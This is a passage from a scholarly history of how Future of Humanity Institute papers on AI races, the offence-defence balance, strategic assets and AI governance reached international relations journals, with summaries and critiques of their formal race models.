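While Bostrom was writing for *Global Policy*, other members of FHI published two articles in security studies journals. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe wrote about the balance between attack and defence in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019, and Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe wrote about strategic technologies in *Security Studies* in 2021. Both articles discuss AI, but neither argument depends on superintelligence. Papers that did depend on superintelligence, or something close to it, continued to appear elsewhere, including in *AI and Society* and in a philosophy book. Dafoe wrote for both kinds of publication, so his work is some of the best evidence about why the papers were published where they were.

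### An AI race with an entry cost

In 2020 *AI and Society* published *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, a successor to the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that it had published in 2016. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, who did not work at FHI, had first circulated the paper in 2018 through UNU-MERIT, a United Nations University institute in Maastricht. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches human intelligence on every kind of problem. They assume that whoever builds one first will have a technology that could dominate the world, which is close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The earlier model had shown that the number of competing teams affects the danger, and Naudé and Dimitri ask how a government could change that number.

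In their model, a team's chance of building the AGI is

a × x/(b + x + y)

where x is the team's own spending on research and y is its rival's. The ceiling, a, is the best chance that the team's technology and knowledge allow, and b is the difficulty of the research. Winning is worth 1. Each unit of spending costs c, which the team pays whether it wins or loses. Economists call this an all-pay contest.

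Each team wants the highest possible chance of winning and keeps spending until it would expect to lose money. It reaches that point when the two teams' combined spending equals

ρ = a/c − b

Suppose both teams have a = 0.5 and b = 1, but a unit of spending costs one team 0.1 and the other 0.125. The first team can keep spending until their combined spending reaches 4, but the second can do so only until it reaches 3. In equilibrium, the first team spends 4 and has a 40 per cent chance of success, while the second stays out. With more teams, only those with the highest ρ take part. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors will probably never be very large, and note that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning.

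This result depends heavily on what the teams want. If the stronger team maximises profit instead of its chance of winning, it spends less, which gives a rival a chance of winning. In the same example, the stronger team spends 0.8 and the weaker team spends 2.2. The stronger team's chance of winning falls to 10 per cent, and the weaker team's rises from zero to 27.5 per cent. A commercial leader could therefore lose to a less efficient rival, such as a state laboratory, that cares only about being first.

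Naudé and Dimitri propose four policies: a second prize for advanced but not dominant AI, public procurement, a tax, and changes to patent law. A second prize makes the race more attractive, so the leading team spends more, which they hope will keep weaker teams out. They also hope governments can attach safety conditions to the AI they buy. But a second prize also makes it more likely that somebody builds an AGI, as they acknowledge, so a government that mainly feared AGI would have little reason to offer one.

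The tax would be highest on an unfriendly AGI and lower on a friendlier one. In the example, a rate of 80 per cent or more would persuade even the stronger team to stay out. Naudé and Dimitri admit that tax havens already make ordinary companies hard to tax, and that governments would eventually have to coordinate worldwide. As with the windfall clause, the winner might also be powerful enough not to pay.

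Teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model choose how much to spend but not how careful to be. The model therefore can't show that having fewer teams makes an AGI safer, and Naudé and Dimitri take that claim from Armstrong and colleagues. The claim usually holds, though in one case of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, extra teams reduce the risk.

### International institutions and race rhetoric

Another 2020 paper, Cihon, Maas and Kemp's *Fragmentation and the Future*, came much closer to IR. It asked whether countries should govern AI through one central organisation or many separate ones. Peter Cihon worked at GovAI, then part of FHI. Matthijs Maas belonged to both GovAI and the law faculty at the University of Copenhagen, and Luke Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They presented an earlier version, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*,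 at a conference in 2020, and *Global Policy* published the refereed article later that year.

Cihon and colleagues draw on the history of regimes for the environment, trade and security. In international relations, a regime is the rules and organisations through which states manage a shared problem. A central body is more efficient than several overlapping ones and carries more political weight, but it may be slow to act and hard to repair once it starts to fail. Strict rules also tend to put states off joining, so a body may have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

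Other effects of a central body depend on how states design it. If several organisations deal with AI, a government can take an issue to whichever one is most likely to give it the answer it wants, which is called forum shopping. A central body might prevent this, but forum shopping is sometimes useful, and separate organisations may learn to coordinate without anyone in charge. Cihon and colleagues expect fragmentation to continue for now and recommend watching whether the organisations start to coordinate on their own. They think a well-designed central body could do good, but locking in a bad design could be worse than having no central body.

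They apply these trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, a term AI researchers use for machines that outperform people at every task, but only as a test case. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible could still use most of the analysis, which is not true of Naudé and Dimitri's paper or much of Bostrom's work.

Researchers outside Oxford were also writing about AI races. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the dangers of describing AI development as a race and the dangers of an actual race. Politicians and companies were using this language more often, and China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. Such talk can encourage developers to cut corners even if nobody was already racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered what AI researchers could do about these dangers and how people might describe AI development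 in more cooperative terms.

The argument resembles one that IR scholars know well. In "Anarchy Is What States Make of It", published in *International Organization* in 1992, Alexander Wendt argued that states become rivals partly by treating each other as rivals. But Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper for a different audience. They presented it in New Orleans in February 2018 at the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), created by two scientific societies for computing and AI research, about eleven weeks after the manuscript's date of 15 November 2017. The paper appears on pages 36 to 40 of the proceedings and shared the conference's best paper award. Neither author worked at FHI. According to CSER's *Best Paper Award* announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh directed CSER and Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge.

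### Superintelligence as an explicit assumption

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), FHI's fullest treatment of policy for superintelligence in these years, appeared as a chapter in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which S. Matthew Liao edited and Oxford University Press published in 2020. The three authors, all members of FHI's Governance of AI Program, finished a first version in 2016.

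The chapter assumes that superintelligence may arrive this century, without arguing that it is likely, and discusses what would follow for policy. It suggests that readers who reject the assumption can treat the discussion as an intellectual exercise.

Bostrom and colleagues also look for changes of direction that people with very different political ideologies should accept, without choosing between those ideologies. If someone now gives economic equality a weight of X, the special circumstances of superintelligence might be a reason to give it a weight of f(X) instead. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount, so on a ten-point scale a weight of 2 becomes 4 and a weight of 6 becomes 8. They call this a "vector field" because it assigns a direction of movement to each starting point. The approach works only if superintelligence affects different ideologies in similar ways, and they argue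 that it sometimes does.

"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" groups its policy aims under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency includes avoiding catastrophic failures of coordination. In one such failure, developers racing each other neglect safety, and the paper cites a model of such a race. In another, countries that protect artificial minds from exploitation lose business to countries that don't. Better global institutions might prevent these failures, as might a path of development that gave one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary.

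In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, if superintelligence gave each of two actors more reason to harm the other, the general advice would be to put more emphasis on attacking each other. The exclusion makes sense for a list of shared aims, but an international relations scholar would probably start with this case, which is essentially the security dilemma.

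### When larger forces favour the defender

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) focuses on the security dilemma. International relations scholars use "offence-defence balance" to mean how easy attacking is compared with defending. The balance was central to Jervis's account of the dilemma, and most later scholars treated it as a fixed feature of an era's technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens to it when both sides spend more.

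Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a weakness in earlier definitions of the offence-defence balance. Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as the ratio of offensive to defensive spending an attacker needs to win. If $3 million of offence is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, the balance is 3:1. This implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which need not be true. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead use a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when it invests A and the defender invests D. They can then increase both investments and see which side benefits.

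Their invasion model shows why the answer can change. In their main example, the front has ten points, and no more than one unit of troops can usefully fight at each. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice as many troops there as the defender has. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can.

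If each side has one unit, the attacker sends it all to a single point, where it meets 0.1 units of defenders. It loses twice that number, so 0.8 units get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender can put half a unit at every point. Larger armies therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

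Two examples from the Second World War illustrate the mechanism. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but, partly because of the cost, didn't extend it along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been considerably safer. In 1944 the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops along the French coast, then concentrated their own on five beaches in Normandy. Germany could have defended every plausible landing site more easily if both sides had had much larger armies, but if both armies had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything. Because both examples rely on counterfactuals, they illustrate the model more than they test it.

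The same reasoning applies to zero days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side searches for them independently. If each finds two, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5, and if each finds all ten, none are left for the attacker to use. AI that makes flaws cheaper to find has the same effect as more spending. It may help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, provided that defenders find flaws faster than new ones appear. Defenders also benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

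Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough for OD-scaling:

- a fully defended point is safe
- a defender with enough resources can fully defend every point
- at lower levels of spending, the attacker can find gaps
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does some damage if it succeeds at any

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If every defensive missile has a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target, five attacking missiles get through when both sides fire ten, and fifty get through when both fire a hundred. If a ship fills the air with missiles, some of them interfere with each other, so larger arsenals continue to favour the attacker. Drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might eventually close every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from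 certain.

Whether larger forces favour the attacker at first depends on how one measures success. The number of invaders who get through rises at first, but the share falls from the start, from 80 per cent when each side has one unit to 60 per cent with two and 40 per cent with three. The number is the right measure for a hacker who needs only one working flaw. A general who must avoid losing most of an army might care more about the share, and by that measure larger armies help the defender throughout.

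Garfinkel and Dafoe never mention superintelligence in their main text. AI matters to their argument because states could expand their forces quickly with software that is cheap to copy and drones that may become cheap to build. They decline to say whether this would make war more likely, because international relations scholars still disagree about how the offense-defense balance affects the risk of war. Their footnotes cite eight articles from *International Security*, one from *World Politics* and one from *International Organization*.

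The article went online on 22 August 2019 and appeared in a special issue on emerging technologies and strategic stability. Other contributors wrote about autonomous weapons, 3D printing, hypersonic missiles and cyber operations. That December, Garfinkel and Dafoe also published *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) in War on the Rocks, an online magazine for people who work in national security.

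### What makes an asset strategic

FHI's other article in a security journal was about trade and technology. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) asked which goods and technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of government. Officials often call an industry "strategic" to attract money for it, and scholars had been arguing about the word since at least the 1950s. The article begins with the US-China trade dispute and the Chinese government's plan to promote ten "strategic industries".

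Ding and Dafoe summarise their theory in a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is an asset's economic or military value. An externality is an effect on others that a firm or a branch of the military doesn't take into account, so it invests too little or takes too many risks. Nationalisation here means how much the externality affects one country rather than spreading to its rivals. It doesn't refer to state ownership.

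Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. Nuclear weapons are extremely important but may still score low, because governments already manage them and have taken the externalities into account. Basic medical research has large external benefits, but they spread easily to other countries, so funding it does not help a government beat a rival, though there may be other good reasons to fund it.

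The externalities take three main forms:

- Cumulative: early leaders gain advantages that make it hard for others to enter. China's defence firms still lag behind the best makers of aircraft engines, even with state support, because development is costly and takes a long time to learn.
- Infrastructure: a technology benefits the whole economy or military, so no single firm can capture all the gains. American railways did this between about 1850 and 1890.
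- Dependency: supply comes from a few sources that an enemy could cut off. In the First World War, the British naval blockade stopped Germany importing nitrates from Chile, which it needed for explosives.

Ding and Dafoe test the framework on the US-Japan technological rivalry of the late 1980s. They find that American officials repeatedly misidentified which technologies were strategic, and that the officials' policies failed to achieve their stated goals. They then apply the framework to debates about AI. A project with a decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case of the cumulative form, because its early lead would prevent anyone else from competing. But the theory doesn't depend on such a case and applies equally well to nitrates and railways.

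Ding and Dafoe were well placed to write for *Security Studies*. Ding was a doctoral student in Oxford's politics department, a researcher at GovAI and a fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford and directed GovAI. They posted *The Logic of Strategic Assets* as a preprint in January 2020, and the journal published the final version online on 3 June 2021. In one footnote they thank an anonymous reviewer for pointing out that states may weigh economic and military strength differently, which is a small but direct sign that a referee connected the theory to debates about grand strategy.

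### Why the papers went where they did

| Work | Venue | Main support | Role of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | AIES conference, 2018 | Conceptual argument | The subject is AI in general |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | *Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2019 | Formal models, wartime examples | None |
| Naudé and Dimitri | *AI and Society*, 2020 | Formal model | AGI is the prize |
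| Cihon and colleagues | *Global Policy*, 2020 | History of other regimes | Advanced AI is a test case |
| Bostrom and colleagues | Book chapter, 2020 | Conceptual argument | Assumed throughout |
| Ding and Dafoe | *Security Studies*, 2021 | Theory, US-Japan case | Not needed |

One possible explanation is that IR editors were unreceptive to papers on superintelligence. Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, came close to suggesting this in a 2017 talk at EA Global in Boston. He had presented his AI work at political science workshops, where none of the doctoral students thought it was crazy. Their difficulty, he said, was that "the discipline doesn't entirely support work on the future". When somebody at Yale asked how he would be empirical about it, he answered that it is hard to get data on the future, "but we try".

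His remarks are about colleagues and students in general, not editors or a particular submission. They suggest that the obstacle was a shortage of data rather than hostility to the subject. Dafoe's own talk showed that IR has the same problem with war, one of its oldest subjects. He extrapolated from deaths in past wars to argue that most of the expected harm from war comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more. No such war has happened, so nobody can check the estimate against a real case.

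The two articles show that security studies editors were willing to publish work on AI by FHI researchers. The special issue's editors wanted work on new technologies, which may have made acceptance easier, but *Security Studies* published Ding and Dafoe's article in an ordinary issue. Both journals are well known to security specialists, though neither is among the few that nearly all IR scholars would call core. Neither article relied on superintelligence, so their publication doesn't show how editors would have treated one that did.

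Journals don't normally announce what they reject, so such papers may be absent from IR journals because editors rejected them or because nobody submitted them. Even a series of rejections could be ordinary, since a journal that accepts one submission in ten has a 53 per cent chance of rejecting six typical papers in a row. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn thank "several anonymous reviewers" in the 2018 version of their chapter but don't say who commissioned the reviews. It may have been the book's publisher or a journal that saw the paper earlier.

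A better-supported explanation is that many of the authors wanted to reach readers outside security studies. Bostrom, a philosopher, and Armstrong, who trained as a mathematician, didn't need to publish in core IR journals to get a job or a promotion. Ding, who was starting a career in political science, had good reason to want an article in *Security Studies*. Cihon and colleagues were advising on institutions that governments had yet to build, and *Global Policy* is partly intended for officials. Computer scientists could act directly on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice about how to talk about AI, and AIES was a good place to reach them.

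A researcher's discipline didn't determine the venue. Garfinkel's contact address on the offence-defence article was at Oxford's philosophy faculty, while Dafoe, an international relations scholar, wrote about superintelligence for a philosophy book. Publication speed doesn't explain much about the choice of venue either. AIES published very quickly, but the race model took almost two years to go online at *AI and Society*, longer than Ding and Dafoe's article took from preprint to publication.

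The papers' contents explain more of the difference. Both security articles begin with a question that IR scholars were already asking, identify a gap in earlier answers, and offer a concept that others can apply to their own cases. Bostrom's openness paper cited nothing from an IR journal, and Naudé and Dimitri's model has competing teams but no rival states. Referees at a core IR journal would probably have asked for major changes to either. Dafoe evidently knew how to meet their expectations, but he wrote differently about superintelligence.

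The paper by Cihon and colleagues is the main exception. It used IR concepts and the history of real institutions but went to *Global Policy*. A preference for readers in government can explain that choice, but a lack of theory or cases can't. Authors may also choose a journal based on what they expect referees to say. Someone who has been asked "How will you be empirical about this?" at a seminar may decide not to submit a paper on superintelligence to an IR journal. In that case, the discipline's habits would have kept the paper out before any editor saw it.

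Authors also had options other than journals. Dafoe told his audience in Boston that much of the thinking on AI strategy was "not public yet", and FHI issued a good deal of its later work as reports. For much of this research, authors may have been choosing between a report and a journal rather than between *Global Policy* and *International Security*.

Dafoe's record doesn't fully separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the form. His security articles left out superintelligence and engaged closely with existing IR research, while the chapter with Bostrom and Flynn assumed superintelligence and added little to IR theory. A paper that described the danger of a catastrophic AI race in terms IR scholars already used would be a clearer test. Dafoe later tried this in a race model with Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager.

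## The race model enters a core IR journal, 2021 to 2024

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model reached a core IR journal in a new form on 17 November 2023, when the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published "Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races" online. The 29-page article appeared in print in 2024. Its authors are Nicholas Emery-Xu, then a doctoral student in economics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA); Andrew Park, who had moved from UCLA to Uber; and the political scientist Robert Trager.

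Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most research on arms races concerns quantitative races, in which states stockpile weapons they already know how to make. Qualitative races, in which states compete to develop a new technology, have received much less attention. In models of quantitative races, states that know more about each other's strength tend to face less risk of war. Armstrong and colleagues had found that in a qualitative race, knowing more could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine when each finding holds.

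### A race the leader can lose

The later paper keeps most of the original model, including the random capabilities between 0 and μ, the trade-off between safety and winning, enmity (*e*), and the three cases of what the competitors know. It renames the earlier paper's score, capability minus safety, as performance.

The competitors are now two states instead of any number of teams and, more importantly, the state with the better performance can lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate its chances of winning with a contest success function, the kind of formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe applied to attackers and defenders. Economists use these functions to study patent races, and IR scholars use them to study war. Some depend on the ratio between the two efforts, so 20 against 10 gives the same odds as 2 against 1. Others depend on the difference, so 20 against 10 is far more lopsided than 2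 against 1.

The article uses a difference form called the logistic function. If one state's performance is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

The parameter *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 5, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. In the limit, as *m* grows, the leader always wins, as in the 2016 model.

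*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the article, gives two reasons for preferring the difference form. Averages over the ratio form break down when efforts can be zero, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer had argued from historical battles that the ratio form suits only ideal conditions.

Decisiveness should be low when researchers are searching many ideas for one that works, and high when a new technology refines an old one. Emery and colleagues apply this to AI in the draft. If developers can build transformative AI by running known algorithms on more computers, a lead in resources will probably decide who wins the race. If they need an idea nobody has had yet, luck matters more.

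### Why luck makes states more careful

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous. The simplest case is two states that know they have equal capability. If one of them cuts its safety, *s*, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. By the same reasoning as in the original model, the cut gains it *m*ε*es*/4 and costs it ε/2. The two are equal when

*s* = 2/(*em*)

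With *e* = 0.9, the states choose a safety of 0.44 if *m* is 5 and only 0.11 if *m* is 20. In the 2016 model, where the slightest lead wins, they would choose zero.

Luck also makes a clear leader more careful. In the 2016 model, a state that is 0.5 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.56. With *m* = 5, it chooses 0.69 and wins about 70 per cent of the time. Its rival, which had no chance of winning in the 2016 model, chooses 0.36. The less capable and less careful state therefore wins more often, but both states are safer than before, and in this example the gain in safety outweighs the rival's better chance of winning.

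When neither state knows any capability, the equilibrium is

*s* = μ/(2*eP*)

where *P* is the chance that a state's capability, once luck is added, still falls between 0 and μ. With no luck, *P* is 1 and the formula is the one from 2013. More luck makes *P* smaller, so safety rises. For μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, the values in the article's main example, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent with no luck, 11 per cent when *m* is 10, and zero when *m* is 4.

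### Secrecy and openness

In the article's best-known result, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, the order reverses when *m* is about 6.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, and the weaker one then has little reason to gamble. If they find that they are close, they may cut safety drastically to get ahead. These close races cause most of the risk when capabilities are public, and they are also where a little luck matters most. As decisiveness falls, cutting corners helps less, and both states quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, most of the risk comes from weak states that don't know how weak their rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these states respond more slowly to falling decisiveness because a small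 amount of luck hardly changes their chances.

These are the risks of disaster in the main example, in per cent. The private and public percentages for *m* = 4 and *m* = 7 come from the draft. It gives *e* as 0.2 beside them, but they fit only 0.9, the value used in the figure it cites. The other entries follow from the formulas.

| Decisiveness | No capabilities known | Only own known | Both known |
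|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 4 | 0 | 36 | 31 |
| *m* = 7 | 7 | 45 | 47 |
| No luck (2016 model) | 20 | 49 | 49 |

On this account, the 2016 warning about information holds only in highly decisive races, and even then it can be weak. In the bottom row, secrecy and openness are equally dangerous because μ and *e* are almost exactly at the point where the safer choice in the original model switches from one to the other.

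The private column has a problem, however. When μ is close to zero, the two states have practically the same capability and so have nothing to hide, and all three cases should lead to the same level of safety. With *e* = 1 and *m* = 5, the public and no-information formulas both give 0.4, but the article's private formula gives 0.28. The draft's derivation seems to treat luck as a change in a state's capability, whereas in the contest success function luck acts on performance, and the two are equivalent only when there is no luck.

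The error makes secrecy look more dangerous than it is. Solving the private case directly from the contest success function, with *m* = 4 and the other values as in the table, gives a risk of roughly 23 per cent instead of 36. The risk with public information is 31 per cent, so secrecy is still safer at this level of decisiveness, where the article finds openness safer. Openness may still be safer at other values, as it sometimes is in the 2016 model, but the printed formula doesn't establish the general result. The finding that decisiveness makes races more dangerous is better supported, since it also holds for the public and no-information cases, where the formulas pass this check.

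### When the loser can cause the disaster

In the 2016 model, only the winner's precautions matter. But real programmes run tests along the way, and the eventual loser may have an accident before the race ends. During the space race, for example, the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded about two months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's choice and 1 − γ on the loser's. The 2016 model has γ = 1, and at γ = 0.5 the two choices count equally.

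The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser matters, regardless of what the states know. When they know neither their own nor each other's capabilities, safety equals its old level multiplied by 1 − *e*(1 − γ). With *e* = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, this factor is 0.55, so in the main example with *m* = 10, safety falls from 0.89 to 0.49 and the risk of disaster rises from 11 to 51 per cent.

Part of the reason is that safety becomes a public good, whose benefits go partly to others. A state still bears the full loss of performance from its precautions but gets less of the protection when it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution. Countries have cut sulphur emissions more than nitrogen oxide emissions, which the researchers attribute to a larger share of the benefit from cutting sulphur staying at home. When capabilities differ, the loser also tends to be the weaker and less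 careful state, so giving its choices more weight increases the danger.

Enmity makes all of this worse. It can be high because two states are bitter rivals, or because the technology would greatly change the balance of power between them. Even hostile states have little reason to neglect safety for a slightly better fighter jet. But if a race is highly decisive, or the loser's precautions matter nearly as much as the winner's, the risk can approach its maximum while enmity is still low.

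In a last extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a technological disaster, citing research suggesting that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. A democracy racing an autocracy then chooses less safety than it would against another democracy, because the autocracy takes less care over safety. The result depends on this assumption, which the article does not test for technology races.

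### Four races and a bomb

The article applies the model to four historical races, chosen to vary how far behind the laggard was and whether the capabilities were public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for intercontinental missiles as an example of a large gap between rivals that is hidden by secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Argentina and Brazil could see that they were far behind and stayed out of the race.

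The space race is an example of a small gap that was publicly known. The launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. In South Africa's nuclear programme, the gap was also small but was kept secret. The government assembled its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to respond because none knew how far the programme had got.

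These cases illustrate the model but are weak evidence for it. The missile race shows how many weapons the United States built, but little about how carefully it built them. It also looks more like a quantitative race, the kind the article was meant to move beyond. It is hard to name the state that South Africa was racing. Each combination of gap and secrecy has only one case, and the authors already knew its outcome. The article also gets some details wrong. It describes South Africa's first bomb as thermonuclear, when it was a simpler fission weapon, and dates the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk to 1982 instead of 1979.

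The making of the atomic bomb is a better illustration because it shows decisiveness changing over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily and tested the bomb in 1945, even though Edward Teller and others still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

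This sequence fits the prediction that states take more risks as the path to success becomes clearer. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it another reason to hurry. In the model's terms, enmity and decisiveness rose together, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

### From advanced AI to military technology

The June 2022 draft is recognisably the same paper, but it emphasises a different subject. Its competitors are "firms or states" racing to build transformative AI, and its title refers to information hazards, Bostrom's term. Its stated target is the 2016 finding about information, which it criticises over several pages. It also takes the distinction between the control problem and the political problem from Bostrom's openness paper, and discusses whether companies should publish their language models' code.

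In the published article, the competitors are states and the prize is a "dangerous new military technology", with AI and biological weapons as the main examples. The abstract no longer mentions AI. The article discusses arms races and war at greater length and cites two studies from the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* itself, one by Michael Wallace and one by Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito. Emery-Xu and colleagues also added the historical cases and the section on types of government.

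The draft cites four works that Bostrom wrote alone, including *Superintelligence* and his openness and vulnerable world papers. The only work of his that the article cites is the 2016 paper he wrote with Armstrong and Shulman. The draft cites *Superintelligence* for the idea that states may race for technologies that "will give them a sudden increase in capability over other states". The article keeps the sentence but changes "will" to "could" and drops the citation, so the idea behind a decisive strategic advantage appears in the journal without that term or its source. The article also refers to "substantial global risks" where the draft refers to "existential risks".

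The dates don't establish whether the journal made Emery-Xu and colleagues play down superintelligence. Most of the changes were already in a version they dated 26 August 2023. An undated page on Emery-Xu's website has the new abstract and lists the paper as "revise and resubmit" at the journal, meaning that the editors had asked for changes before deciding. Neither source gives the date of the first submission. The authors may have rewritten the paper because referees asked them to, or beforehand, to suit the readers they hoped to reach.

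Besides two anonymous reviewers, the article thanks participants at the American Political Science Association's 2021 meeting and at two conferences in 2022, one on great power competition and one on emerging technology. Any of these people could have suggested more history or less AI. The interest in IR was already present in the draft, which opens with the same sentence as the article, on the importance of uncertainty in the study of arms races, and cites many of the same IR scholars.

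The journal still allowed some discussion of advanced AI. The article cites a survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance that AI would surpass people at every job by 2060, and it quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The change of emphasis suggests that the authors, the referees or both expected an IR audience to care more about a general problem of military technology than about AI in particular. It doesn't show what the editors would have done with the 2022 draft.

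Trager also knew this audience well. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Robert Trager*, he has published in *International Organization* and *International Security* and was an associate editor of *International Studies Quarterly*. He is also International Governance Lead at GovAI, formerly FHI's AI policy group, according to its page *Robert Trager*, and GovAI hosts the 2022 draft on its website. The article lists his affiliations as UCLA and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

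### A second model, still unpublished

Trager was working on a related model with Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft dated November 2022, they ask when states deploy a dangerous technology before learning to make it safe (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022). Their model is dynamic, so a state can wait, learn more and respond to its rival's progress. They assume each state can see how much the other knows.

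The two states begin with different levels of knowledge, numbered from one to three, and each has some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a newer version makes a state more likely to win but also makes a disaster more likely. At level three, the technology is no longer dangerous, and the first state to reach that level wins safely. Losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, and a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1.

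Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is low (0.3), and one state is at level two and the other at level one. If the newest version available to a state has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster, fear of that outcome can lead both states to hold back, and in the model the race then ends in disaster about 4 per cent of the time. If safety research cuts that chance to 16 per cent, both states deploy their newest versions at once, and the overall risk rises to about 17 per cent. Economists call this risk compensation. Further safety improvements reduce the overall risk, but in this example they must be large to bring it back to about 4 per cent.

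The second finding is that close races are not always the most dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners on safety, the laggard waits and the gap keeps both states safer. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on cutting corners, and the danger falls once it catches up. The 2016 model does not show this because its laggard has no chance against a leader that has chosen its level of safety correctly. Governments hoping to make a race safer by staying ahead would need to know whether their rival was likely to give up or to gamble.

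In a companion paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study one way to avoid a race, a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't making bombs. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* article cites this work when it suggests sharing technology with laggards to keep them from racing.

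"Safety Not Guaranteed" doesn't appear to have reached a journal. The draft is marked preliminary, GovAI's page *Safety Not Guaranteed* lists no journal, and Trager's publication list on his Oxford Martin profile includes the article with Emery-Xu and Park but not this one. That doesn't mean a journal rejected it. Dafoe has since moved to Google DeepMind, where he directs work on frontier safety and governance, according to GovAI's page *Allan Dafoe*, and the authors may not have finished the paper.

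The draft was already written for IR scholars. It opens with the Manhattan Project and competition among great powers, discusses Eisenhower's decision to let commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without asking him first, and compares the model with earlier work on arms races. It calls the prize a "decisive strategic (military or political) advantage". Stafford and colleagues had presented the work at FHI, GovAI, Dartmouth College and the same 2021 political science meeting as the other paper.

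## How far later IR work cited these papers, 2016 to 2026

The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* article took most of its rules from the race model, which it cited. But one of its authors, Robert Trager, works with GovAI, so the article can't show how far FHI's papers reached IR scholars outside the institute's circle. The notes in individual articles are more useful for this than citation counts, the usual measure, which for these papers are a poor guide to reach within IR in particular.

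### What the indexes count

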